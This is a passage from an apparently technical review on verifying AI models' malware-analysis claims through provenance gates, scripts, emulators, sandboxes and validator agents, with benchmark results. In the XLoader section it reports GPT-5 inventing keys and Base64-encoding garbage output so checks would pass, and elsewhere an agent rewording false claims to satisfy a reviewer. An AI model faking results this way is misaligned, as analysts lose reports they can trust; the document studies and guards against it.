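Most of the gain came from missing less malware. The prompt encouraged this with an instruction to answer "malicious" if either output contained convincing evidence. Efe and Raina also improved Flash-Lite's results without a second decompiler by giving it a checklist of suspicious behaviours, which raised its score with Ghidra alone from 75.0 to 88.9. With the checklist, it did worse on both outputs together (85.1) than on either one alone. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse with both.

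They also tried combining the two outputs only when the single-decompiler verdicts differed, which seemed likely to take less computation. This scored lower than always combining them for all five smaller models. Some malicious programs looked harmless in each output alone but not in the two together, so matching verdicts weren't a safe reason to skip the combined check. The programs were small and unpacked, and real malware would probably be harder for every version of the test.

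### When several tools repeat one piece of evidence

In the earlier "credential_dump_enabled" example, a string extractor and a decompiler both showed the same text. If a script also copies it into a field called "capability_hint", a model receives three records that seem to show password theft, though all come from one place in the file. No tool has made a mistake, so comparing their outputs won't expose the problem.

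Santos-Grueiro makes this objection and names SentinelOne's pipeline, writing that agreement between tools doesn't reveal whether their records depend on each other. His test set, RARE-Bench, measures the harm from treating such agreement as evidence. He wrote harmless C programs and compiled each in several variants. The clean variant has nothing added, the adversarial one contains misleading text or symbols, and the control has harmless extra content. These variants give the same results on a fixed set of inputs, so any claim that the adversarial one has an extra capability is false. Another variant, the positive control, contains proper evidence for a claim, which shows whether a check rejects true claims too.

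#### How the Provenance Gate works

Santos-Grueiro's remedy, the Provenance Gate, adds a step to the Support Gate and also runs as ordinary code.

1. Take the records that the Support Gate would count towards the claim.
2. Merge all records that come from the same location in the file, or from the same event during a run.
3. Under a broader version of the rule, also merge records from different locations if the lookup table shows that they derive from a common source.
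4. Count each merged group once and apply the same threshold again.

In the example, the three records become one. If the rule for the claim requires more than one record, the claim drops to "insufficient", but the observation that the text exists is kept. Grouping can't make weak evidence stronger, because several separate strings are still only string evidence.

#### What the tests found

In the earlier of two tests, Santos-Grueiro ran GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 20 programs, which gave 40 drafts containing evidence repeated from one origin. The Support Gate validated the false claim in 23 drafts, while the Provenance Gate validated it in none. Both gates kept all 40 true claims from the positive controls.

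The two gates checked identical drafts, so differences in the models' wording can't explain the result. Santos-Grueiro also reran the comparison after giving each record its own made-up origin. In that rerun, the Provenance Gate made the same decision as the Support Gate in all 384 comparisons, which shows that the gates had differed because of the information about origins.

The later test used real output from Ghidra, angr and r2pipe (an interface to radare2). For each of 16 new programs, Santos-Grueiro combined the records from all three tools into one input and gave each input to the same two models. He calls the resulting reports fused drafts.

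| Drafts | Claims validated by the Support Gate | Claims validated by the Provenance Gate |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, all records from one location | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| False claim, different locations with a common source | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| True claim | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| False claim, clean program | 6 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| False claim, control program | 4 of 32 | 4 of 32 |

The gate validated all 32 false claims that rested on shared evidence when it counted records separately, and none when it grouped them by origin. When it merged only records from the same location, it still validated the 16 false claims whose records came from different locations but had a common source. Grouping can't fix the errors in the last two rows, and the gate left all ten in place, so a claim that passes it can still be false.

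The extra tools had helped create the false support. When Santos-Grueiro gave the models one tool's output at a time for eight of the programs, none of the 48 drafts reached the threshold for the false claim, and 47 cited no usable record. He couldn't establish why the combined input produced more citations, because combining the outputs changed the repetition, tool labels and prominence of the text at the same time.

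Using a single tool isn't a good solution, though, because it can lose true claims. The gates validated all 16 true claims with Ghidra alone, but only nine with r2pipe and five with angr. The false rejection rates were 0%, 44% and 69%, against 0% for the fused drafts.

#### Where the grouping rule can fail

The Provenance Gate can group records only if their shared origin is in the lookup table, so records in separate groups may not be independent. For example, a malware author could plant two misleading strings in different parts of a file, and the lookup table would not connect them.

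The tests were also small and artificial, like those of the Support Gate, and used only two models and no live malware. The gate produced no false validations in 32 drafts, so it handles the pattern it was built for, but how often that pattern occurs in real malware is unknown.

Grouping could also lead analysts to reject true claims in real malware analysis. A program may write its Run key in just one function, and the outputs of four tools that decompile that function still count as one group of evidence. A rule that requires two groups would reject the claim, even though one reachable call with the right registry path is enough to prove that the program can write the key. The 72 true claims in the two tests had enough evidence to pass after grouping, but a real finding may not. Each kind of claim should therefore have its own rule for what evidence is sufficient, and agreement between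 tools should count as a check on whether they decoded the code correctly.

The SentinelLABS pipeline could adopt a simple version of grouping, since its final reports already attach an address to each capability. A script could compare the addresses behind each agent's AGREE and merge the AGREEs whose addresses match. It would have to convert them first, because tools can give the same code different addresses. In Wijayadi and colleagues' tests, for example, Ghidra added 0x100000 to the base address, and angr added 0x400000 for some programs. Without the conversion, the script would count one function as several pieces of evidence.

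## Running the code: scripts, emulators and sandboxes

Comparing tools' output can show that they decoded a function correctly, but not what the function does when it runs. An analyst can check a claim about behaviour by running the relevant code and looking for the expected result, such as a decrypted file, a network request or a new registry entry.

A script is the easiest way to check an AI's analysis by running code, because it only repeats one of the malware's calculations. An emulator runs a piece of the malware's own code and takes more effort to set up. A sandbox runs the whole sample on an isolated machine and records what it does. This usually takes the most work to do well, because the machine has to resemble a real victim's.

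### Asking for a script instead of an explanation

A model that has read a decryption routine can write a script that does the same job. The script is easier to check than a description because it runs on the sample and produces output the analyst can inspect, such as an unpacked program, a list of decrypted strings or the malware's configuration (the settings its author built in, including server addresses).

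Suppose a model reports that 16 bytes at some address are text encrypted with RC4, a common cipher, under a certain key. Decrypting the bytes tests this claim, because the output will look random if the key, the address or the cipher is wrong. Only 95 of the 256 possible byte values are printable characters, so the chance that 16 random bytes are all printable is (95/256)^16, or about one in eight million. A readable domain name therefore confirms the cipher, the key and the address together.

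The same reasoning works for hidden function names. Some malware replaces the names of the Windows functions it calls with hashes, which are numbers calculated from the names. VMRay's *Agentic AI for Malware Analysis* (2026), a webinar summary from a company that sells a sandbox, describes agents that hash every function name in a Windows library and look for matches with the stored hashes. With 1,000 names and a 32-bit hash, the chance that a stored hash matches a name by accident is about one in four million, so if the model has misread the hashing routine, the script should find no matches.

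An analyst who already knows what one string decrypts to can use it as a test. VMRay gives the example of Mirai, a botnet that hides its strings with XOR. The analyst tells the agent that a sequence beginning 4A 56 56 52 should decrypt to "admin", and the agent finds the key, 22 in hexadecimal. But XORing those four bytes with 22 gives "http", so the published example is wrong. Running a script would have exposed the mistake immediately.

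Models do much worse when they have to work out the result without running anything. In *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH*, Kim, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 634 malicious files written in JavaScript, PowerShell or VBScript and asked for the indicators (URLs, domains, IP addresses and file names) in each file. GPT-5.6 Terra found 91.7% of the indicators that appeared in plain text, but the strongest models found only 31% to 46% of those that a file assembled through its own logic. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best overall score, yet about 31% of the indicators it reported weren't on the list that two security experts had compiled by hand.

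Smaller models often repeated example indicators from the prompt in place of missing ones. Kim and colleagues gave one of these models string-decoding tools and extra training, which raised the share of its reported indicators that were correct from 31% to 48%.

### The script in G DATA's lab

G DATA's analyst let his models run code. His lab, described in March 2026, consists of two virtual machines (simulated computers) on a 12-year-old laptop with 16 GB of memory. One runs REMnux, a Linux system for malware analysis, and holds the AI clients, Claude and OpenCode. The other runs Windows 10 and has only an internal network connection, so that malware can run there. The models access it through a remote command line and x64dbg, a debugger that pauses a running program and shows its memory.

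The lab took a weekend to build. The laptop can't run the Windows debugger machine and Ghidra at the same time, so the analyst has to choose one before each analysis. He recommends at least 32 GB of memory.

He tested GPT 5.1, GPT 5.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, starting with easy samples. His most striking result was the Python decryption script that cut a six-hour task to 30 minutes. GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 both wrote working scripts, but the scripts worked only on that sample. He allows another hour to check a script and adapt it to similar files, which brings the time saving to 75%. That figure comes from one sample, though, and he already knew what a correct script should produce.

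A working unpacker settles claims about which payload the file contains, where the encrypted data is, which algorithms protect it, and how the two stages are related. The analyst therefore tells the models to save their scripts as files. By default, the models tend to type short commands that nobody can rerun later.

### XLoader, where the keys exist only at run time

XLoader, an information stealer, is a harder test because it is protected by several layers of encryption, each with its own key. In *Beating XLoader at Speed*, Bukhteyev (2025) describes analysing version 8.0 for the security company Check Point. He exported everything IDA Pro had recovered, uploaded it to ChatGPT with the sample, and let GPT-5 write and run Python scripts there.

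GPT-5 worked out that the outer layer used RC4 twice with different keys, but it didn't have them, because XLoader calculates them while running. Bukhteyev then connected the model to x64dbg. GPT-5 set breakpoints, which pause the program at chosen addresses, and read both keys from memory along with a few bytes of the decrypted program.

GPT-5 had to explain how XLoader calculates each key and check its explanation against these captured values. Next, it wrote a script to decrypt the program from the file alone and compared the result with the captured bytes, which matched. The whole job took 39 minutes and 39 requests to the debugging tools.

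| Task | Time for the prompts | What the analysts had to add |
|---|---|---|
| Unpack the outer layer | 39 minutes | Changes to make the script work on other versions |
| Decrypt the hidden functions | Not measured | A hint about a second encryption scheme, and repairs to the search for key parts |
| Identify the hidden Windows functions | 55 minutes | Ten rounds of error reports |
| Decrypt 175 strings | 20 minutes | Nothing, as the first script worked |
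| Decrypt the first 16 of 64 domain names | 48 minutes | Two places in the code that set up key material |

A script that works can still miss encrypted functions. GPT-5 first found 90 small routines that decrypt hidden functions, and the resulting script recovered 77 functions. When Bukhteyev loaded the result into IDA Pro, many blocks of code were still unrecognised and several functions still encrypted. GPT-5 identified a second kind of routine only after he pointed out that some functions began with invalid code. The final count was 101 functions across three decryption schemes.

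The output also can't show what the decrypted data means. XLoader hides its real servers among dozens of decoys, so the script proves that the 16 domain names are in the file but not that the attackers control any of them. The list should be checked before it is added to a blocklist.

### How a script can cheat

A script tests a claim only if it calculates the answer from the sample. G DATA's analyst checks for the crudest kind of fake, a script that prints an invented server address.

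In the XLoader work, GPT-5 produced good-looking answers in subtler ways. When it lacked a key, it sometimes made one up. When a wrong key turned a string into garbage, it applied Base64, which encodes any bytes as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols, so the output would always pass a check for readable characters.

Bukhteyev responded by adding rules to the prompt. Every specific number had to come with a quotation from the exported code and its address, or be labeled "UNPROVEN" with a plan for checking it. The model could not transform output to make it look right, but had to look for the error and rerun the test.

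Prompt rules reduce cheating, but the analyst can also test for it directly:

- **Read the script and search it for its own output.** A server address that appears in the code as plain text is suspicious.
- **Change one byte of the encrypted data in a copy of the sample.** With ordinary RC4, exactly one byte of the output should change. A stored answer stays the same.
- **Run the script without an internet connection.** It then can't look the answer up.
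- **Run it on another sample of the same malware.** Success is strong evidence that the script really extracts the data. Failure proves less, since the XLoader unpacker was genuine and still failed on other versions.

If the model copies a key from a debugger into the script, the script will decrypt the sample correctly but won't test any claim about how the malware calculates the key.

### Emulating one function

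A script requires the model to rewrite the malware's calculation correctly, whereas an emulator runs the malware's own code. The analyst or the model supplies the code, the starting address and the inputs the code expects. The emulator returns a log of the functions called, with their arguments, and the final contents of memory.

Running the code works especially well for shellcode, the small piece of machine code that an exploit runs, because shellcode often needs little from the rest of the file. In G DATA's example of a malicious Office document, the shellcode built the URL of the next stage as it ran. The three models needed different amounts of help.

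- GPT 5.1 first looked for macros and found the file odd, but saw no proof that it was malicious. After the analyst told it to look for the equation editor exploit, it located the shellcode, emulated it with Speakeasy and printed the URL.
- Sonnet 4.6 recognised the likely exploit and gave the right verdict on its own. It needed steering only to recover the URL.
- GPT 5.1-mini failed several times with Unicorn and then again with Speakeasy, after which the analyst stopped using it for this task.

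The emulator Unicorn simulates only a processor, so someone has to write replacements for the Windows functions that the shellcode calls. Speakeasy, an emulator from the security company Mandiant, already imitates many of them, but shellcode that calls a function it doesn't imitate can still stop early.

The two successes also depended on the analyst's prior knowledge. He had analysed the document before, and says he asked Sonnet for the URL only because he knew there was one. An analyst who accepted Sonnet's first answer on a new sample would have had a correct verdict but no indicator to block.

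Emulation can also mislead when the inputs are wrong. A decryption function given an invented key will run without errors and return garbage, and one given a plausible but incorrect address may decrypt the wrong data. Code that waits a long time or depends on values from earlier in the program may never reach the part the analyst wants to examine. The record of the run should therefore include the starting address, the inputs and the emulator's version, so that another analyst can repeat it.

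A successful emulation shows only what the function does with the inputs it was given. On the support ladder, it counts as running the function but not the program. To support the claim "this program can download a file from this address", an analyst still has to show a chain of calls that leads to the function.

### Running the whole sample

A sandbox runs the complete sample, ideally with everything the sample looks for, such as documents, a logged-in user and an internet connection. The sandbox logs the processes the sample starts, the files and registry keys it changes, and the network requests it makes.

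*Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) reports that every agent it reviewed that runs code also reads the code. The two kinds of analysis help each other. VMRay describes an agent that sees a new file in the sandbox log and then looks for the code that wrote it. The agent can also look in the log for behaviour it has found in the code.

#### Matching events to claims

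Take the claim "the function at 0x401230 writes a Run key". The log can confirm it in four steps.

1. Write down the expected event before looking at the log. Here it is a change to a registry value under a path ending in CurrentVersion\Run.
2. Keep only the events caused by the sample or by processes it started or took over. Windows itself writes to the registry all the time.
3. Compare the details. A write to a different registry key doesn't support the claim, even though it is a registry write.
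4. Check the address separately. An ordinary log shows that the program wrote the key, but may not show which function did it.

The last step needs a debugger. If the disassembler assumed that the program starts at 0x400000 in memory but Windows loaded it at 0x7D0000, the function listed at 0x401230 is now at 0x7D1230. A breakpoint there shows whether the function runs, and stepping through it shows whether it makes the write.

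Sandbox reports contain conclusions as well as recorded events, and a check has to use only the events. *Trident* (2026), a study of models' verdicts based on sandbox reports, used reports on more than 90,000 programs from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many security tools. It removed nine fields that the platforms had calculated rather than observed, including ATT&CK techniques and verdicts. It also left out CAPA, a supposed sandbox, because CAPA analyses code without running it. If a check treats such conclusions as events, a claim can pass because another tool made the same guess from the same code.

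A logged event can also confirm less than it seems to. If XLoader contacts one of its decoy domains, the log proves that the contact happened, but not that the attackers use that server.

### Why a missing event proves little

If the log contains the predicted event, the claim is almost certainly true, but a missing event could mean either that the claim is false or that the run missed the behaviour.

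If a sandbox revealed half of the program's real behaviour, then for the earlier report with 50 claims, 10 of them false, it would record events for 20 of the 40 true claims and none of the false ones. An analyst who rejected the 30 claims without an event would reject all 10 false claims and 20 true ones, giving a catch rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of 50%. If the sandbox revealed 95% of the behaviour, only 12 claims would lack an event, two of them true, and the false rejection rate would be 5%.

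If a share *p* of the claims is true and the run reveals a share *s* of the true behaviour, then a share *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*) of the unconfirmed claims is still true. However, nobody knows *s* for a new sample, and malware authors work to keep it low.

One way they do this is to detect the sandbox. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) reports a test of four major sandboxes against al-khaser, a public collection of evasion checks. Only 17 of its 228 checks (7%) got past at least one sandbox, but a single working check is enough for malware to hide everything it does, and sandbox makers have had plenty of time to prepare for a public collection. The paper's remedy is a system in which a model helps write rules that make the sandbox intervene at such checks. The system then reruns the sample and repeats the process.

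Malware may also need a trigger. The hook-removing function that Xuan and colleagues studied acts only under certain conditions, such as running inside a protected browser process, so an ordinary sandbox run could miss it.

Many malicious programs also do little until they receive a command, and the attackers' server that sends it may have been offline for months. *LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis* (2026) addresses this by having a model build a stand-in server based on the malware's communication code. This could also test the model's reading of that code, because if the malware accepts and carries out a command from the stand-in, the model probably got the protocol right.

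XLoader combines several of these defences. It looks for virtual machines and analysis tools and may never run its malicious code if it finds them. It decrypts important functions just before use and encrypts them again afterwards. Before any of 20 sensitive Windows calls, it also encrypts almost all of its program in memory, so a sandbox that copies the memory at that moment captures very little readable code.

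A missing event counts against a claim if the analyst can show that the relevant code ran. If a breakpoint at 0x401230 triggers, the function there runs to its end, and the registry doesn't change, the function probably doesn't write a Run key, at least under those conditions. Static analysis can also explain an empty log. In a sample called DamascenedPeacock, the system built by Xuan and colleagues found signs of sandbox evasion that the published expert report hadn't listed. Those signs give an analyst good reason to distrust an empty log from that sample.

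One recorded contact disproves the claim that a program never contacts a server, but no run can prove a negative claim like this. Similarly, the URL from the Office document's shellcode was enough to overturn GPT 5.1-mini's verdict that the document was clean.

### Confirmation at run time, measured on vulnerabilities

The best measurements of this kind of check come from research on software vulnerabilities, not malware. *Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for out-of-bounds errors, in which a program reads or writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. Ordinary program analysis traces how an attacker's input could reach a risky memory operation, then GPT-5.4 reads the code along that path and writes a claim.

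Three agents then test each claim by running the program. The Strategist chooses the kind of input, the breakpoints and the evidence that would confirm the claim. The Verifier creates the input and runs the program in a debugger. If the result is inconclusive, the Explorer repeats the run with more breakpoints, and the Strategist revises the plan. The agents stop when they have confirmed the claim, ruled it out or reached a fixed number of attempts.

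A crash counts as confirmation only if its location, type of memory access and cause all match the claim. If the program doesn't crash, the Verifier uses Valgrind, a tool that detects invalid memory accesses. If Valgrind finds nothing, the Verifier inspects the memory directly. Malware checks need to be just as strict, because seeing a sample write some registry value doesn't confirm a claim about a Run key.

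The researchers tested Veritas on 20 known vulnerabilities in ten open-source projects, and it found 18. For programs containing nine of the vulnerabilities, they ran the check on all 623 of GPT-5.4's claims, and it confirmed no false ones. For the rest, they checked 334 of 3,344 claims and found two false confirmations. If that sample is representative, a full check would have falsely confirmed about 20 claims. They don't report how often the check rejected claims about real vulnerabilities.

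On average, checking a claim took 276 seconds and cost $1.79, while producing one with GPT-5.4 took 30 seconds and cost $0.30. At those rates, checking all 3,967 claims one after another would have taken about 300 hours and cost about $7,100, so the researchers checked only a sample of the claims about the larger programs.

The comparison with AFL++, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs, also shows that the absence of a crash is weak evidence against a reported error. AFL++ had eight hours and three processor cores for each vulnerability. It raised no false alarms but triggered only two of the 20 known errors, so rejecting every claim that didn't produce a crash would have meant rejecting 18 true ones.

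Malware would probably be harder than this benchmark. An out-of-bounds error has an exact definition that Valgrind can test, while "captures user input" can take many forms. The benchmark programs also contained no code to evade a debugger, and the researchers had compiled them without optimisation, which makes code easier to recover.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often comparing a model's claims about malware with sandbox events catches errors. Some systems could make this comparison, such as MAD-AGENT, which *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) lists as combining static analysis, sandbox runs and threat intelligence. But the available studies measure other things. *Trident* measures verdicts, and Xuan and colleagues confirmed their system's new findings by hand. VMRay says that combining sandbox data with static analysis is "significantly more accurate"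 than either alone, but gives no method or data.

Part of the difficulty is finding a reliable reference. Kim and colleagues used reports from four malware-analysis platforms only to cross-check their own labels. The reports mixed text from the file with events from the run and details the platform had added, and they could miss indicators when malware evaded the sandbox. A study that treated such reports as the truth would count some correct model claims as errors.

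### Which check can settle which claim

The most useful check depends on what the claim says, and some claims can't be settled by running anything.

| Claim | Check that can settle it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| This data is encrypted with RC4 under this key | A script whose output matches captured bytes or a strict format | Whether the program uses the data |
| This number stands for a certain Windows function | A script that hashes every function name | Whether the program ever makes the call |
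| This shellcode downloads a file from this URL | Emulating the shellcode | What the server would send |
| The program writes a Run key | A sandbox event with the right registry path | Which function writes it, unless a debugger recorded this |
| The program stops if it detects a sandbox | A debugger that changes the result of the test, to see whether the program continues | Whether there are other such tests |
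| The program deletes files on command | Emulating the function that handles the command, or a run with a stand-in server | Whether the attackers ever sent the command |
| The program contacts no server | None, although a run can disprove it | Behaviour that the run didn't trigger |
| The file is malicious, or its purpose is sabotage | None | Everything the analyst has to judge |

Forcing a program past a test in the debugger shows what the code behind the test can do, but not that the program would do it on a real victim's computer.

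G DATA's analyst also added verification passes, in which a model rechecked details such as IP addresses, hashes, file paths, registry keys and line numbers against the sample, then appended its corrections to the report. He tried this on samples he had already written reports about, so he could easily spot the errors that survived all five passes. Some of these errors concerned where the malware installs itself. Events recorded in a sandbox could settle many such claims, provided the sample runs normally.

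The passes also used many tokens because the model had to analyse the sample again each time. For most purposes, the analyst finds a subscription cheaper than paying 5 to 20 euros per analysis. The connection to x64dbg was especially expensive, while Ghidra's decompiled code used fewer tokens than a raw disassembly. VMRay gives a much lower estimate of $0.10 to $1 for a full analysis task but doesn't explain how it arrived at it.

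Verdicts were the least reliable part of the reports. The models often misjudged how important a finding was, and when they had access to VirusTotal results, they mostly adopted the scanners' verdicts. This is a poor strategy for G DATA, whose analysts receive the samples that scanners and other automated tools have failed on. The analyst told the models never to base a verdict on VirusTotal, but this only partly helped. He found that an experienced analyst was still needed to notice the misjudgements and ask the questions that corrected them.

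## Validator agents that re-examine findings

Some claims need a judgement that scripts and sandboxes cannot make, such as whether an app's permission to draw over other apps is enough evidence of a fake login window. A validator agent makes that judgement. It is a second model, or the same model with a separate prompt, and its only task is to test the claim. The five verification passes in G DATA's lab were a simple version of this, and some errors got through all five. Other designs change more than the prompt, and a few researchers have measured how much the extra agent helps.

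### How a claim moves through the loop

Malaika, the Android malware analysis system built by Qian and colleagues, illustrates the loop. Before any model reads the app, ordinary program analysis picks out reachable functions that call sensitive parts of Android or contain suspicious strings, and ranks them by how many of these calls and strings they have. Each function then goes through the following steps.

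1. An agent called the Explorer reads a summary of the function. It can ask for the function's callers, or for a summary of the class (the group of related functions) around it, until it can state a behaviour and the evidence for it.
2. The Explorer searches a database of ATT&CK entries, which returns the ten closest matches. It may attach a technique label only if one of these fits the behaviour.
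3. A second agent, the Reviewer, checks whether the evidence is sufficient, whether the reasoning follows from the code, and whether each label came from the search.
4. The Reviewer accepts the finding or returns it with feedback, and the Explorer continues the investigation.
5. Another agent, the Summarizer, writes the report from the accepted findings and must not add labels of its own.

When the Reviewer returns a finding, the Explorer can gather more evidence for a true claim that had too little. But the Explorer can also learn from the feedback what the Reviewer accepts, and may resubmit a false claim with better wording and no better evidence.

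A model can also accept true claims that a fixed rule would reject. In one app that Qian and colleagues describe, a component queues incoming text messages, and Android later starts the background task that sends them over the internet. No chain of calls connects the component to the task, so a reachability test would not link the stolen messages to the network request, but a model that reads both pieces of code can.

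### What separates the validator from the first agent

A validator can differ from the agent it checks in its model, tools, prompt and access to the binary. The three designs below differ on these points.

| System | Model | What the validator works from | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaika | The same model for every role, DeepSeek-V3.2 in the main tests | The Explorer's finding and evidence | Accept the finding or return it |
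| Binary Ninja Sidekick | A different model | The binary, with extra checks of its own | Try to break the claim |
| Project Ire | Microsoft doesn't say | The log of the analysis, and statements from human experts | Flag claims without support |

Changing only the prompt is the easiest option, but the second agent may find the same wrong explanation convincing. Giving it different tools helps catch errors introduced by the first agent's tools, which is the idea behind SentinelOne's peer-review round. Access to the binary matters most for errors in the evidence itself. A validator that sees only the first agent's evidence can notice that a permission doesn't prove input capture, but not that the decompiler dropped a line.

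### Sidekick's draft, verified and rejected findings

*Analysis that cross-examines itself* describes a validation agent in Sidekick, the AI assistant in the Binary Ninja disassembler. The agent starts in the background whenever the main agent records a finding. This is the vendor's product description and gives no error rates, so it does not show how well the agent works.

Each finding is marked as draft, verified or rejected. The validator can mark a finding as verified only with concrete evidence from the assembly, the tool's intermediate code or the program's memory. If reading the code isn't enough to settle a claim, an analyst can give the validator a debugger or tools that solve for the inputs needed to reach a piece of code. A claim that none of these methods can prove stays in draft, with a note of what is missing.

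In the vendor's example, the validator checks a claim that the program survives restarts by writing a Run key. It finds the call that sets the registry value, confirms three cross-references to that call, and finds the name of the new entry, "SvcUpdate". It marks the finding as verified but warns that the call might fail without administrator rights, a possibility it didn't test.

That warning is probably unnecessary. The key in the example is under HKCU, the logged-in user's part of the registry, where ordinary programs can normally write. An analyst who followed up the warning would spend time on a question that is already answered. The evidence is also all static, so "verified" here means "reachable" on the support ladder, not "executed".

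Verification is on by default, but users can switch it off for a workspace to save tokens. Binary Ninja suggests doing so for exploratory work, where catching an occasional false claim isn't worth checking every claim.

### Project Ire's validator

Project Ire, Microsoft's system for classifying files, adds the result of each function it analyses to a log called the chain of evidence. A validator compares the claims in the system's report with this log. The validator also draws on "expert statements" from malware reverse engineers on the project's team, but Microsoft doesn't explain what form these take.

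One published example involves a program that disables antivirus software. The system correctly found a function that registers the process names of security products, such as avp.exe and 360Tray.exe, and another that ends processes with matching names. But it misidentified a third function as a defence against debuggers. That function checks a value in memory and may then trigger two processor interrupts, 0x29 and 0x3. The validator flagged the claim as unsupported, and Microsoft later fixed the problem by updating its decompiler rules.

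The malware author may not have written the function. Windows programs use interrupt 0x29 to shut down immediately when they detect damaged memory, and compilers insert such code automatically.

The flagged claim is still in the published report, with a note that it "could not be fully validated against expert statements". An analyst who reads the paragraph will see the note, but a script that copies behaviours from the report into a database might omit it. Any copy of a flagged claim should therefore include the flag.

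Microsoft published two early tests of the whole system. The easier one used malicious Windows drivers from a public database and harmless ones from Windows Update. Ire found 83% of the malicious files (its recall), and 98% of the files it flagged as malicious were malicious (its precision). The harder test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools couldn't classify, all created after the models' training data ended. Precision was 89%, recall was 26%, and Ire flagged 4% of the harmless files.

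These rates imply that a little over half of the files in the harder test, perhaps 2,200, were malicious. Ire would then have flagged about 650 files, about 70 of them wrongly, and missed about 1,600 malicious ones. A validator can't help much with the missed files, because it can remove a false reason for calling a file malicious but can't supply a reason the first agent never found. Microsoft gives no results with the validator switched off, so how much it contributed to the high precision is unknown.

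Microsoft's *Project Ire* page describes the validator's job as stopping "at the evidence boundary rather than overclaim". It also mentions more than one "conviction case" (a detection strong enough to justify automatic blocking), while the original announcement mentioned only one. The page still describes use inside Microsoft Defender as a future step.

A newer case shows the same caution. According to a summary of Microsoft Research's *Inside Project Ire’s discovery of an evasive malware sample*, Ire identified a variant of the LOTUSLITE backdoor that behaved like the known family but shared none of its indicators. The file contained readable text naming the hacking group Mustang Panda, but Ire did not attribute the file to the group.

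### What Malaika's Reviewer added

Qian and colleagues switched off one part of Malaika at a time and ran each version three times on 20 Android apps. In the table, a label is "true" if it matches the published documentation of the app's malware family and "false" otherwise. The percentages are calculated from the average counts.

| Version | True labels | False labels | Share true | Cost per app |
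|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 75 | 37 | 67% | $0.33 |
| No Reviewer | 78 | 40 | 66% | $0.17 |
| One agent in place of the separate roles | 44 | 22 | 67% | $0.13 |
| No static-analysis tools | 42 | 121 | 26% | $0.12 |
| No ATT&CK search | 45 | 97 | 32% | $0.19 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, for comparison | 159 | 110 | 59% | $1.54 |

The Reviewer made much less difference than the tools or the search. Without the static-analysis tools, the model had to browse the decompiled files and relied on permissions, suspicious strings and isolated functions. Without the ATT&CK search, it chose techniques that were too broad or stronger than the code supported, and sometimes used outdated or invalid IDs. Both versions appear to have kept the Reviewer, since the researchers describe removing only one component each time. If so, the Reviewer let through about 100 false labels in each version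 and did not make up for the missing evidence.

The Reviewer's small effect may be real even though the raw counts are noisy. The average precision per app rose from 65.0% to 67.6%, and the spread between runs was below one percentage point for both versions. For each false label it removed, the Reviewer also lost one true label and added about a dollar in cost.

Results on MalEval, the 255-app benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, were similar. The Reviewer raised the scores for matching the documented behaviours from 68.8 to 69.4 and for report quality from 55.7 to 56.2. It lowered the failure rate on trojans from 69% to 54% but raised it on adware from 68% to 71%. The malware categories average fewer than 40 apps, so a few apps can change these rates a lot.

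Claude Code found about twice as many true labels as Malaika but three times as many false ones, at almost five times the cost. Malaika stops investigating once the Reviewer has accepted five malicious findings, which saves money but may explain some of the true labels it missed. Switching Malaika to GPT-5.4 did not help, as it produced 64 true and 57 false labels and cost $1.67 per app.

#### Why some "false" labels may be true

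The answer key documents malware families, so a correct label can count as false. This happened to some of Claude Code's labels on the GolfSpy app. Three of Malaika's labels on GolfSpy also counted as false, although the Reviewer had passed all three. The first was the unsupported claim about fake windows. The second, for running shell commands, was based on network code that chooses between actions built into the app, and the researchers found no code that starts a shell. The third, for scheduling tasks, was correct, because the app uses Android's alarm service to restart its background services.

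Conversely, if a model claims a technique that the family is known for but this app lacks, the label still counts as true. The scores are therefore better for comparing versions of a system than for estimating how many of its claims are false.

### Letting ordinary code decide

Like the Support Gate, some systems let a model propose claims but use a program with fixed rules to judge them. Two other studies evaluated this kind of design, but neither tested it on malware binaries.

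*MEVINCE* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns ATT&CK techniques to written malware reports. A model first extracts each behaviour with its source passage and a status, such as "observed", "background" or "advice to defenders". The model then accepts, rejects or abstains on each candidate technique, citing the passages it used. A verifier made of ordinary code checks that the cited passages exist and that they describe behaviour observed in the malware, or a stated capability where the rules allow one. If an accepted technique has no valid citations, the decision changes to "abstain".

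The researchers tested the MEVINCE verifier on 55 reports. They used the same model answers with and without it, so any difference came from the verifier. It removed 25 false labels and three true ones, which raised average precision from 36.6% to 38.4%. If the averages across reports also hold for the total counts, it removed roughly 9% of the false labels and 2% of the true ones. Those rates are close to those of Malaika's Reviewer, but the MEVINCE verifier used no extra model calls.

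In a report on malware called Medusa, the model assigned the technique "Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol" based on a sentence about data theft that didn't mention any protocol. The verifier correctly rejected the label, but it did so because the technique had been only a weak match in the search, not by reading the sentence as an analyst would. She and colleagues note that their checks show that a cited passage exists, but an expert might still find it insufficient. Their reference labels are also incomplete, so some of the 25 removed labels may have been correct.

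In their case study of the njRAT worm, a model that read the report without searching ATT&CK gave three false labels, while a version that searched it for candidate techniques gave 12 because it accepted candidates with weak evidence. In Malaika, the search greatly reduced false labels, perhaps because the Explorer searches only after finding a specific behaviour and the label must match what the Explorer saw.

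#### EVIDENT and the cost of giving the decision back to the model

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 200 warnings about possible memory and integer errors in Android's Linux kernel drivers. Forty of the warnings were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. Wrongly dismissing a warning hides a bug, much as rejecting a true claim about malware hides what the malware does.

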